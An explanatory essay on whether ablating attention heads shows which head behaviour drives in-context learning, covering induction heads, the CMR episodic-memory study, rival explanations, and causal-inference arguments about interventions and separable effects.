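# Do ablation experiments show which behaviour of an attention head causes in-context learning?

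## Attention heads, in-context learning and ablation

In-context learning is a language model's ability to improve its predictions by using earlier parts of its prompt, without changing its trained weights. For example, a model that has just read ten English words, each followed by its French translation, will often translate the eleventh. Most large language models today are transformers, neural networks that read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, assign a probability to each possible next token. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier positions to later ones. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 heads, and a model with seven billion parameters may have about a thousand. Because in-context learning depends on information from earlier in the text, researchers trying to explain it look first at the heads.

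The standard experiment is an ablation. Researchers pick out heads that show some interesting behaviour, remove them, and check whether in-context learning gets worse. If it does, the heads matter. But because of how a head is built, the ablation does not show whether the behaviour that got them picked is the reason they matter.

### What one head computes

The usual description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic analysed very small transformers. Every position in the text has its own vector, a list of numbers that initially represents the token at that position. Each layer of heads reads these vectors and adds its results to them. Multilayer perceptrons, the other main component of a transformer, also do this, but without moving information between positions. The running sum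 at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it.

What a single head adds to the stream at position i is a weighted sum over that position and all earlier ones:

out(i) = Σ A(i, j) · O V x(j), summed over all j ≤ i

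Here x(j) is the head's input from the residual stream at position j. The matrix V extracts information from x(j), and the matrix O writes it into the stream at position i. The two matrices always act together, and their product, the output-value part of the head, determines what the head writes if it attends to a given position. The weights A(i, j) are the attention pattern. They are positive and sum to one over j for each i.

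The query-key part sets the weights. The head multiplies x(i) by a matrix Q to get a query, multiplies each x(j) by a matrix K to get a key, and takes the dot product of the two, which is large when query and key point the same way. Leaving aside a constant scaling factor, this gives the attention score:

s(i, j) = Q x(i) · K x(j)

The softmax function then turns scores into a pattern by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 for three positions become weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, to two decimals. If the scores are halved to 2, 1 and 0, the weights become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A plot of the scores has the same shape in both cases, but the first head takes 87% of its content from one position and the second takes 67%. Only the pattern enters the sum, so a description of a head's scores describes what the head does only indirectly.

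We can also know exactly where a head attends without knowing what it contributes. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record every attention pattern, and then run it again with those patterns frozen. The second run does not need the query-key computation, so all that remains is the information the heads move. Two heads with identical patterns can have different effects, with one making the attended token more likely and the other making it less likely. A large attention weight also does not always mean that a head has moved much information. When nothing in the text matches, many heads attend to a default position, often the first token, and the vector they take from it tends to be small.

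### How one head feeds another: the induction head

Information added to the residual stream stays there unless a later component cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while one head typically works with 64 or 128, so many heads can write to it without interfering with each other. A later head can read an earlier head's output through its queries or keys, which affects where it attends, or through its values, which affects what information it moves.

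The best-known case of such cooperation is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and makes that token more likely to be predicted next. In the sequence A B C D A B, the sensible guess for the next token is C, because C followed B last time. In the simplest version, two heads in different layers produce that guess. The head in the earlier layer, called a previous-token head, attends one step back at every position and adds a record of the previous token to the current position.

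| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | D | A | B |
| Record of the token before | none | A | B | C | D | A |

The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 6, its query is effectively "B". Its keys come from the bottom row of the table rather than the tokens, so the query matches position 3, where the record is B. Position 2 holds the token B but scores low because its record is A. Softmax gives position 3 most of the weight. The output-value part then copies the token there, which raises the logit of C.

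A single layer of ordinary heads cannot do this. An attention score depends only on the two streams it compares, and without the earlier head, nothing in the stream at position 3 would show that B came before it. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. The pair in the table is the minimal design, but there are others. Some induction heads match several preceding tokens. There is also evidence of a different route in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous B and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it.

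Tracing the weights like this is rarely practical in large models, so researchers identify induction heads by their behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by two properties they show on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output raises that token's logit (copying). Because the tokens are random, the model can't predict them from knowledge of which words usually follow which.

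The induction score captures only the attention half of this definition. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, draw 50 random tokens r(1) to r(50) and repeat them. At each token of the second copy they record the weight that the head gives to the token that followed it in the first copy, and they add these weights up:

induction score = Σ A(second copy of r(i) → first copy of r(i+1)), for i = 1 to 50

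The score is an average over 1,000 random sequences, divided by the total attention so that it falls between 0 and 1. For example, with only three tokens, a head that gave weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to the right places would score 0.8. The formula does not include the output-value part, so a head could in principle score near 1 without copying anything.

In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues describe two heads that count as induction heads on random tokens but, on other text, do something that the prefix-matching score does not measure. The first has a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20, on a scale from −1 to 1. Given the same sentences in English, French and German, it attends to the word in the earlier language that corresponds to the one coming next, and on balance its output favours the correct translation. The second, with a prefix-matching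 score of 0.94, helps to sort made-up lines of text into categories, and puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category.

A function vector head is an attention head whose output summarises the task shown in the prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word, and can make the model perform that task when inserted into another run. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found such heads in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* by taking each head's average output on correct prompts, inserting it into runs on prompts with shuffled answers, and measuring how much more probable the right answer became.

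### Two measures of in-context learning

Papers on in-context learning measure it in different ways. Many use few-shot accuracy, which is accuracy on a task that the prompt demonstrates with a few worked examples. A prompt might read "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", and the model is right if it continues with "Lima". If the model gets 80 of 100 such prompts right, but only 50 after some heads are removed, the removal lowered its few-shot accuracy by 30 percentage points. Yin and Steinhardt give ten worked examples in each prompt and use 100 prompts for each of 19 tasks.

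The examples can make a very large difference. Todd and colleagues took questions from six simple tasks, such as giving antonyms and naming capital cities, and kept only those that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, answered correctly after ten examples. Without examples, a prompt such as "Peru:" does not show that the task is to name a capital, and the model answered 5.5% of the same questions correctly.

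The other measure, the token-loss difference, needs no task. It is the model's loss at the 50th token of a text minus its loss at the 500th. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions have lower loss. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 5% at position 50 (a loss of about 3.0) and 7.4% at position 500 (a loss of about 2.6), the difference is 0.4 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. Yin and Steinhardt, who named the measure, average it over 10,000 texts because the 500th token of any one text may happen to be hard to predict. Olsson and colleagues call the quantity the in-context learning score and subtract the other way round, so a more negative score means more learning from context.

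Olsson and colleagues say that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary. By the 50th token a reader can usually tell the language and the kind of document, so any later gain by the model must come from finer detail. In their models with at least two layers, the difference in loss was below 0.15 nats early in training, then rose within a short stretch to about 0.4 and stayed there. Induction heads appeared in the same stretch. This timing is a large part of why they proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, though they describe their evidence for large models as correlational.

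Token-loss difference reflects everything that a long context helps the model predict, including recurring names, the topic and the author's habits of phrase. Few-shot accuracy isolates the ability to learn a task from examples. A head that copies a surname from 300 tokens back can lower the loss at token 500 without helping the model learn to give antonyms from examples.

### Removing a head

An ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an average or another uninformative value to see what the model does without it. To test an attention head, a researcher measures in-context learning in the intact model, runs the model again with the head's out(i) replaced at every position and all other weights unchanged, and compares the two results. Olsson and colleagues set the output to zero and liken the method to a knockout experiment in genetics, in which biologists disable a gene and infer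 something about its function from what goes wrong. Yin and Steinhardt use the head's average output instead, because later layers have never received a zero there and may go wrong for that reason alone.

Components downstream of an ablated head compute from the altered residual stream. In the example above, removing the induction head removes the push towards C. Removing the previous-token head has the same effect, because the induction head then has no record of B to match. Yet the previous-token head did not itself attend from the second B to C or raise the logit of C. An experimenter who saw only the worse prediction could not tell the two cases apart.

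Ablating an attention head removes all of its properties together: its attention patterns on repeated random tokens and on ordinary prose, the way its attention scores vary with distance, what its output-value circuit copies and suppresses, and any output that later heads may depend on. The fall in few-shot accuracy or token-loss difference is the joint effect of these losses, but a claim about mechanism attributes it to one property. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) points to the resemblance between a head's attention scores and human recall. Work on induction heads points to prefix matching and copying, and work on function vector heads points to the task summary. A head can have more than one of these properties, in which case ablating it supports each explanation equally. Showing that in-context learning depends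 on the named property therefore requires evidence beyond the fall itself.

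## The episodic-memory study and the explanations its ablation leaves open

Ji-An and colleagues compared attention heads with people recalling a list of words. They found heads whose attention scores rise and fall around an earlier token much as human recall does around a remembered word. When they removed the heads that most closely resembled human recall, in-context learning got worse in most of the models they tested. Their measure of resemblance, however, covers only a small part of what those heads do.

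### Free recall and the CMR model

In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words one at a time and then name the words they remember, in any order. After naming one word, they tend to name another that was near it in the list, which psychologists call temporal contiguity. For example, someone who has just named the tenth word is more likely to name the ninth or eleventh next than the second. People also move forwards through the list more readily than backwards, a tendency called forward asymmetry, so the eleventh word is more likely to come next than the ninth.

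Researchers plot both tendencies against lag, the distance in the original list between the word just named and the next one named. Going from the tenth word to the eleventh is a lag of +1, and from the tenth to the ninth is a lag of −1. Ji-An and colleagues reproduce data from 171 people in which the participants with the best recall had a sharper curve and a larger forward asymmetry than the rest.

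The context maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model explains these curves with a temporal context, a slowly changing record of what a person has recently seen. The record is a vector t, and every word updates it:

t_i = ρ t_(i−1) + β t_i^IN

Here t_(i−1) is the context before word i, and t_i^IN is the context that the word brings in. The parameter β, between 0 and 1, sets how far each word shifts the context, and ρ keeps the context vector's length at 1. During study, CMR stores each word with the context that came just before it.

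Suppose β is 0.6, which makes ρ 0.8, and a person studies the words A, B, C, D and E, each of which adds its own separate component to the context. After C, the context contains 0.6 of C, 0.48 of B (0.8 × 0.6) and 0.38 of A (0.8 × 0.48), plus a remainder from before the list. CMR stores D with this context. It stores E with the next context, in which C has faded to 0.48.

The person now recalls C, which brings back a context. This context can be C's own component, the context stored with C during study, or a mixture of the two. CMR takes the dot product of the returning context with the context stored for each word, and the words with the largest products are the most likely to be recalled next. The table gives the products for each case, assuming for simplicity that the returning context fully replaces the previous one.

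| What recalling C brings back | A (lag −2) | B (−1) | C (0) | D (+1) | E (+2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's own component | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| The context stored with C | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Half of each | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

C's own component appears only in the contexts stored with later words, so it produces forward asymmetry. The context stored with C resembles those of its neighbours on both sides, so it produces contiguity in both directions. The mixture has both features, so D is the most likely next word and B is more likely than A.

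If β is 1, each word completely replaces the previous context, so recalling C through its own component leads only to D. Ji-An and colleagues call this sequential chaining. The CMR model can therefore also produce a curve with no contiguity beyond the next word.

In the same paper, Ji-An and colleagues rewrite the equations of CMR as a two-layer attention circuit. The circuit resembles the less familiar route to induction, in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position. In CMR, the recalled word retrieves the context in which it first appeared, and that context retrieves the following word. But CMR updates its context one word at a time, while the position information in a transformer does not depend on a running update. The lookup in CMR also has no softmax. They leave open whether CMR describes the mechanism in larger models. They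 measured a narrower resemblance, between a head's scores and a recall curve.

### Measuring the resemblance

To obtain a curve for each head, Ji-An and colleagues shuffled 100 common English tokens and presented the sequence twice. The first copy serves as the study list and the second as the recall phase. For each token in the second copy, they recorded the head's attention scores for tokens in the first copy at lags from −5 to +5, where lag 0 is the same token and lag +1 is the token after it. Averaging over the tokens gave 11 numbers per head.

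They then searched for the settings of CMR whose curve came closest to the head's. The settings are β during study, β during recall, the mixture of the two kinds of returning context, and a scale factor. The remaining error is the CMR distance:

CMR distance = smallest possible value of (1/11) Σ (CMR curve − head's score)² / variance of the head's scores, summed over the 11 lags

A CMR distance of 0 is a perfect fit. In GPT-2 small, the distances cluster around 0.1 and 2.4. Ji-An and colleagues treat heads below 0.5 as CMR-like, partly because many heads between 0.6 and 0.8 had curves that did not resemble human ones. The head with the highest induction score in GPT-2 small, L5H1 (layer 5, head 1), shows both contiguity and forward asymmetry. More generally, heads with high induction scores and a tendency to copy had low CMR distances.

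A model with four adjustable settings can fit many curves, so the study uses a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve that also has four settings as a baseline. Across 12 language models, the top 20 induction heads had an average CMR distance of 0.11 and an average distance of 1.0 from the best Gaussian. For the top 200, the figures were 0.12 and 0.97.

The baseline may be weaker than these figures suggest. If the variance in the formula is the variance across the 11 lags, which is the natural reading, then a flat line at a head's average score has a distance of exactly 1. A Gaussian of zero height is such a line, so an average distance of 1.0 means that the Gaussians fit hardly better than a flat line. That is surprising for heads that peak at lag +1, because a narrow Gaussian centred there should capture much of the shape. The search may often have failed to find the best Gaussian, in which case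 the comparison overstates CMR's advantage.

The study offers a reason why contiguity could be useful. In human memory, when people store or retrieve words unreliably, a β somewhat below 1 maximises recall, because the neighbours of a poorly stored word still provide clues. The best-fitting heads had values of β in the range found in people. In the Pythia models (a family of the same design in sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters), those values rose early in training, while the loss was falling steeply, but many other things change in a model during that period. The argument carries over to language models only if a head's match to the next token is unreliable in a similar way, which the study did not measure.

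### The ablation

Ji-An and colleagues did the causal test on GPT-2, the Pythia family and Qwen-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. In each model, they removed the 10% of heads with the lowest CMR distance, about 14 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, and compared this with removing the same number of randomly selected heads. They ran the models on 2,000 texts of at least 512 tokens from C4, a large collection of web pages, and computed the token-loss difference, subtracting in the opposite order from the one used here.

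In most of the models, but not all, removing the CMR-like heads reduced the benefit of a long context more than removing random heads did. The effect was clearest in models that benefited most from context when intact, such as GPT-2 and Qwen-7B. The intact Pythia models had token-loss differences closer to zero, so ablation had less benefit to remove. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that these models either learn less from context or had training data unlike the C4 texts.

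The comparison with random heads answers one objection, that removing any 14 heads from a small model might do this much damage. In the models with a clear effect, the damage therefore depends on which heads are removed. The paper goes further and describes the CMR-like heads as "not merely an epiphenomenon" but essential to in-context learning.

Ji-An and colleagues then qualify this in two ways. First, when a researcher removes some heads, others may change their output and make up for part of the loss, so an ablation can understate what the removed heads normally contribute. Second, they say they cannot confirm a direct causal role for the CMR-like behaviour, because other characteristics of the same heads might be responsible. They repeat this second point among the study's limitations. The paper is therefore more careful than its title might suggest, and citing it as evidence that human-like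 recall drives in-context learning overstates its claim.

### What a low CMR distance does not tell us

The CMR distance is computed from 11 attention scores before the softmax, which can remove almost all of the contiguity in them. For example, if the token at lag +1 scores 5 higher than its neighbour, the softmax gives it e⁵, or about 148, times as much weight.

A head might have scores of 3, 10, 5 and 4 at lags −1, +1, +2 and +3. This curve resembles the one for human recall, with a peak at +1 and a gentle slope after it. If we ignore all other positions, softmax gives lag +1 a weight of 99.0% and the other three lags a total of 1.0%. A second head might have scores one-fifth as large, at 0.6, 2, 1 and 0.8. Softmax then gives lag +1 52% and the other three lags 48%. The two curves have the same shape, so after rescaling CMR fits them equally well and their CMR distances are the same, even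 though the first head is practically a pure successor-matcher and the second draws almost half of its content from the surrounding tokens.

Some evidence suggests that real induction heads are closer to the first case. Ji-An and colleagues show L5H1's attention pattern as well as its scores, and during the second copy the head attends mostly to the token after the earlier occurrence. They also note that attention scores cover a wider range than human recall curves, and softmax concentrates the weight when the gaps between scores are wide. On ordinary prose, where matches are less clear-cut, the gaps may be narrower and the neighbours may get more weight.

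CMR distance also contains no information about a head's output-value part. The study computes a copying score for each head to describe induction heads, but it chooses which heads to remove by CMR distance alone. The removed 10% could therefore include both heads that copy the attended token and heads that suppress it.

Heads that CMR fits well can attend to different places. Ji-An and colleagues show one whose scores peak at lag 0. It is a duplicate-token head, which attends to the earlier occurrence of the current token and not to what followed. CMR can fit it because, as the numerical example above shows, when recalling C brings back only the stored context, the largest product is the one for C itself. The search also included β = 1, so a head that singles out the next token and treats all other lags alike could in principle get a low distance too. "CMR-like" can therefore describe a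 head that attends to the next token, attends to the repeated token, or spreads its attention over a neighbourhood.

The removed heads also differ from the comparison heads in their position in the model. In GPT-2 small, the Pythia models and three larger models, heads with low CMR distances were most common in the middle and late layers. The paper describes the comparison heads only as randomly selected. If they were drawn from the whole model, they would include more heads from the early layers, so the comparison may partly reflect the difference between layers. In a later ablation of induction heads, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025, *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*) avoided this by taking their comparison heads from the same layers.

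Finally, the study selected heads for removal by their behaviour on shuffled common words, but used web pages to measure the effect of removing them. Shuffled words resemble the lists in human experiments, which was a good reason for using them. But matching repetitions is the only useful thing a head can do on such a prompt, and the same head may do something else on a web page.

### The rival explanations

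Each of these gaps allows at least one explanation of the ablation in which temporal contiguity does no work.

| Explanation | What the model would lose in the ablation | Why it could apply to the removed heads |
|---|---|---|
| Exact successor matching | Attention to the one token that followed an earlier match | Heads with high induction scores tend to have low CMR distances |
| The content written | Whatever the output-value part copies or suppresses | The selection did not take the output-value part into account |
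| Function-vector activity | A summary of the task or format shown in the text | The study did not test the heads for it |
| Support for later heads | Information that later heads need to find the right position | A duplicate-token head can have a low CMR distance |
| General importance of the layer or head | A heavily used component, whatever its attention looks like | The heads cluster in middle and late layers, and the comparison heads were random |
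| Different behaviour on natural text | Something that the heads do on prose but not on shuffled words | The selection used shuffled words and the outcome used web pages |

Exact successor matching is the strongest alternative to the episodic-memory explanation. Induction heads were already the leading candidates for explaining in-context learning, and many of them are among the heads selected by CMR distance. Removing them should therefore reduce the token-loss difference even if the contiguity in their scores had no effect. The episodic-memory explanation adds something only if attention to neighbouring tokens helps beyond what attention to the successor contributes.

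Later measurements give only limited support to the idea of a broad, human-like neighbourhood. Mistry and colleagues trained models the size of GPT-2 small and medium and plotted their induction heads' scores by lag. The scores fell off gradually after the matching token but not before it, so the backward half of the human curve was missing. Most of the decline occurred within two to four tokens, whereas contiguity in people extends over a wide range of distances. In larger models, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) found that predictions for the next token usually peaked at lag +1 and sometimes at lag 0, without a raised neighbourhood around the peak. These results come from random word lists, so they do not rule out that the neighbours are useful in prose. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), which builds on the episodic-memory study, removed heads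 according to their induction scores rather than their CMR distances, so its results bear on successor matching but cannot separate it from contiguity.

What a head writes can matter in ways that its attention on shuffled words does not reveal, as with L5H1. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) breaks the output of GPT-2 small's attention layers into recurring features, each active in a recognisable kind of text. The ten features most strongly tied to L5H1 included many that are active when at least two tokens in a row match an earlier passage, as when a text containing A B C reaches A B again. Another induction head in the same layer, L5H5, mainly responds to shorter matches. In a list that repeats word for word, nearly every match is long, so the prompt used to compute the CMR distance hardly distinguishes the two heads. If long matches are particularly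 reliable guides to the next token, L5H1 could matter for that reason and not because its attention scores slope gently around the match.

Function-vector activity would be a more distant explanation, since it involves summarising the task rather than retrieving a particular token. Bajaj and colleagues mention that it may work alongside induction in few-shot learning. Its relevance to the episodic-memory result is harder to judge because Ji-An and colleagues measured loss on web text, not few-shot accuracy. Web pages contain lists, tables and question-and-answer formats, and a head that summarises such a format could lower the loss late in a document. We can't tell from a head's CMR distance whether it does this.

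A head can also affect predictions through later heads that use its output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traces how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Later heads use this information to turn the attention of a final group of heads away from "John", and that group copies "Mary". The induction heads in this circuit contribute to the right answer without copying it. If some CMR-like heads work this way, removing them damages predictions through a chain of other heads, and the shape of their own scores may explain little of the damage.

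The least specific rival explanation, and the easiest to overlook, is general importance: some heads are involved in several unrelated kinds of prediction. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that ablating head 2 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small had a large effect, compared with the other heads in that layer, both on copying digits from earlier in a prompt and on completing web addresses. An experimenter who had selected this head for either behaviour would see a loss and could easily attribute it to the wrong one. Similarly, if a model's middle and late layers contain most of the heads that use distant context, any label applied to heads from those layers will seem to identify something important.

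A head's behaviour on natural text is another possible explanation, and also a reason to doubt how far the others apply. Removing a head like the translation head that Olsson and colleagues describe could raise the loss on a web page even if the head's behaviour on shuffled words were irrelevant. Attention to the words around a match could also matter little in an exact repetition but help in a paraphrase, where the next word may be a few places away from where a strict match would point.

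Several of these explanations could be true at once. To isolate the effect of contiguity, an experimenter would have to remove the head's attention to neighbouring tokens without changing its attention to the successor or anything it writes from the successor.

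## What removing a whole head can and cannot measure

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one behaviour of a head, such as attending to the neighbours of an earlier match, helps the model learn from context. Let Y(b, o) be the model's performance, where b is 1 if the head shows the behaviour and 0 if not, and o is 1 if the head keeps all its other properties and 0 if it loses them.

| | Other properties present | Other properties absent |
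|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present | Y(1,1): the intact model | Y(1,0): only the behaviour remains |
| Behaviour absent | Y(0,1): the head without its behaviour | Y(0,0): the head ablated |

A head ablation compares Y(1,1) with Y(0,0). A claim that the behaviour is the mechanism also depends on Y(1,0) and Y(0,1), which the ablation does not measure.

### Four heads with the same ablation result

Suppose four models each have one head under study, and each model's few-shot accuracy is 90% with the head and 60% without it, so the head decides the result on 30 prompts in every 100. Suppose also that on those 30 prompts, the right answer's logit without the head is 3 below the strongest wrong answer's. The head's behaviour and its other properties each raise the right answer's logit by some amount, and the model gets the prompt right if the two amounts total more than 3.

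| What does the work | Logit added by the behaviour | Logit added by other properties | Y(1,1) | Y(0,1) | Y(1,0) | Y(0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour | 4 | 0 | 90 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| The other properties | 0 | 4 | 90 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Both are needed | 2 | 2 | 90 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Either suffices | 4 | 4 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 60 |

The ablation gives 90 and 60 in every row. Testing more prompts would make these numbers more precise but would not supply the missing ones. A comparison with random heads would show whether a fall of 30 points is unusually large, but not which row the head belongs to. The ablation also puts no limits on the missing values. If attention to neighbouring tokens mostly brings in irrelevant words, removing that attention alone could raise accuracy to 93%.

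The size of the behaviour's effect can also depend on whether the head's other properties are present. The effect is Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) if they are and Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) if they are not. These differences are 30 and 0 when both the behaviour and the other properties are needed, and 0 and 30 when either suffices. This happens even though the contributions to the logits add in all four models. Each answer is scored as either right or wrong, so a contribution changes the score only if it helps to raise the right answer's logit above its rival's. Two properties can therefore seem to interact even when neither affects the other inside the model.

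### A cause and its properties

*Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes a well-known example of the same problem from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A soprano sings a high note and shatters a glass. The meaning of her words plays no part in this, because the glass would have shattered even if the sounds had meant nothing. That is a statement about Y(0,1), the outcome when the meaning is removed and the sound is kept. Ablating the head corresponds to the soprano staying silent. The glass would then have survived, but this would not show that the meaning broke it, because silence removes both the sound and the meaning.

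Dretske asked whether the content of a belief helps to explain what a person does. *It Is What You Think* quotes his account of a view common among materialists, that a physical event can have a meaning and effects without the meaning helping to explain the effects. Dretske himself thought that meaning sometimes does help. The soprano example shows only that a cause can have a property that is irrelevant to a particular effect. A head's resemblance to human recall could be such a property.

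James Woodward, a philosopher of science, defines causation in terms of interventions. As Frederick Eberhardt quotes his definition, x is a direct cause of z, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some intervention on x changes z while other interventions hold the rest of the set fixed at some value. Here the variables are b, o and Y, so the behaviour is a direct cause of performance if changing b changes Y with o held at 0 or at 1. The behaviour passes this test in three of the four models and fails in the one where only the other properties affect performance. A head ablation therefore cannot establish whether the behaviour is causally relevant, let alone how much it contributes.

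The ablation falls short because it changes several things at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions that a manipulation must meet to reveal the effect of a variable X on an outcome Y:

- The manipulation alone determines the value of X.
- It does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- It does not itself result from something that affects Y by another route.
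- It leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from the manipulation through X to Y.

If X is the behaviour, an ablation meets the condition on control, because the head can no longer show the behaviour. It also meets the condition on where the manipulation comes from, because the researcher runs the same texts with and without the head. But it violates the other two conditions, because everything else the head writes disappears too, which can change the predictions whether or not the behaviour matters. The encyclopedia's example of a manipulation that bypasses X is a drug that has no effect of its own, given to patients who recover because of the placebo effect. Medical trials deal with this by giving a control group a dummy pill. That group gets everything except the drug and is equivalent to Y(0,1).

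If X is the head's whole output, however, the same ablation meets all four conditions, because every effect the ablation has on the predictions passes through that output. Later heads may respond to the change, and some may make up for the loss, but they lie on the permitted path. The fall from 90% to 60% therefore validly measures what the whole output contributes in that model, but not the effect of one property of that output.

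### Separable effects and the nicotine-free cigarette

Statisticians face the same difficulty when a treatment has several ingredients that always come together. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) analyses an example from Judea Pearl. A trial has recorded whether people smoke, whether they have high blood pressure, and whether they later have a heart attack. A manufacturer is about to sell nicotine-free cigarettes, and researchers want to know how many smokers would have heart attacks if they all switched.

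Nobody in the trial smoked such a cigarette. Smokers took in both nicotine and the other components of tobacco, and people who had stopped took in neither. The data therefore cover only the equivalents of Y(1,1) and Y(0,0), while the question is about Y(0,1). Robins and Richardson show that the trial can still answer it under certain assumptions. Nicotine must affect heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, the other components must not affect blood pressure, and no unmeasured factor may influence both blood pressure and heart attacks. Then:

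risk without nicotine = Σ P(heart attack | smoker, z) × P(z | non-smoker), summed over the blood pressure states z

For example, suppose that half of smokers and a quarter of non-smokers have high blood pressure. Among smokers, 6% of those with high blood pressure and 2% of those without it have a heart attack, or 4% overall. After the switch, only a quarter of smokers would have high blood pressure, as with non-smokers, but smokers' risk with or without it would stay the same. Their overall risk would be 0.25 × 6% + 0.75 × 2%, or 3%. If the risk for non-smokers is 1.5%, smoking adds 2.5 percentage points, of which 1 comes from nicotine and 1.5 from the other components.

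These two quantities are usually called separable effects. Each is the effect of one component of a treatment while the other stays fixed. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) explains this with the same cigarette example. *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* (2019) favours them over older measures of direct effects because an experiment could in principle check the assumptions they rest on. Once nicotine-free cigarettes exist, researchers can give them to a random sample of people and check the calculation. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (2025) uses the approach to separate the effects of an operation from those of the anaesthetic.

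The calculation does not work for an attention head. It works for cigarettes because all of nicotine's effect passes through blood pressure and none of the other components' effect does. A head's behaviour and its other properties both act through the same vector, out(i), so the two ablation results contain no intermediate measurement that would separate the effect of the behaviour from that of the other properties.

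How researchers divide up a treatment also affects what they learn. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025) considers treatments that change a third factor affecting both the intermediate variable and the outcome. It argues that the divisions proposed for such cases change the original causal question and miss part of the indirect effect. Dividing a head into "the behaviour" and "the rest" carries a similar risk, because a different division gives a different Y(0,1).

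The missing case is much easier to observe in transformers than in smokers, though. Robins and Richardson describe how one could observe it directly. Researchers would withhold the treatment, record the intermediate variable, return each person to their earlier state, and then give the treatment while holding the intermediate variable at its recorded value. This is usually impossible with patients, especially if the outcome is death, but it is routine with a transformer because a researcher can run the same text again and insert values recorded in an earlier run. The researcher can therefore measure Y(0,1), after deciding what a head without its behaviour would be.

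### What takes the behaviour's place

Removing a behaviour from an attention head does not have as clear a meaning as removing nicotine from a cigarette, because a behaviour is not a substance. Robins and Richardson call a hypothetical outcome well defined if there is reasonable agreement about the intervention that would produce it. For attention there are usually several possible interventions, because the weights at each position sum to one, and weight removed from one token must either go to other tokens or be dropped.

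The head described above puts 52% of its weight on the token after an earlier match and 48% on the tokens around it. A researcher could stop the head from attending to the surrounding tokens in at least four ways.

| Where the 48% goes | Weight on the successor | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| To the successor | 100% | The head writes almost twice as much of the successor's content |
| To the first token of the text | 52% | The head adds some of the first token's content, which is often small |
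| Evenly across all earlier tokens | Slightly over 52% | The head adds a blurred average of the text |
| Nowhere | 52% | The weights no longer sum to one, and the output may shrink |

Each option produces a head that no longer favours the surrounding tokens, but each may give a different Y(0,1). Suppose accuracy stays at 90% when all the weight goes to the successor. The surrounding tokens may have been useless, or they may have helped, with the successor's stronger effect making up for their loss.

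Zili Dong's *Well-defined interventions and causal variable choice* proposes that an intervention is well defined if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable way to identify it. The researcher therefore has to decide which effect to measure before choosing the replacement. Suppose the effect of interest is what the neighbours' content adds while the successor's contribution stays the same. Moving the weight to the successor is unsuitable because it changes that contribution. Moving it to the first token may be suitable if the content there is small.

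CMR-likeness is harder to remove than a set of attention weights. Robins and Richardson point out that setting a detailed variable can be well defined even when setting a coarser variable calculated from it is not. For example, "set this person's blood pressure to 120 over 80" describes a definite state, but "make this person not have high blood pressure" covers many states with different risks. A full set of attention weights is like the exact reading, because a researcher can write it down and impose it on the head. The CMR distance is a single number calculated from 11 averages, and countless sets of scores can produce the same distance.

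A researcher could make a head less CMR-like by scrambling its scores across lags or by lowering the score at lag +1. Lowering that score also destroys successor matching, so a fall in performance would not be evidence that contiguity matters. Setting every score except the successor's to the same low level removes contiguity but may leave the CMR distance small, because CMR with β = 1 can produce such a curve. Adding the same number to all of a head's scores at a position leaves the softmax weights, and therefore the model's output, unchanged, but it raises the CMR distance unless the fitting procedure allows for a shift.

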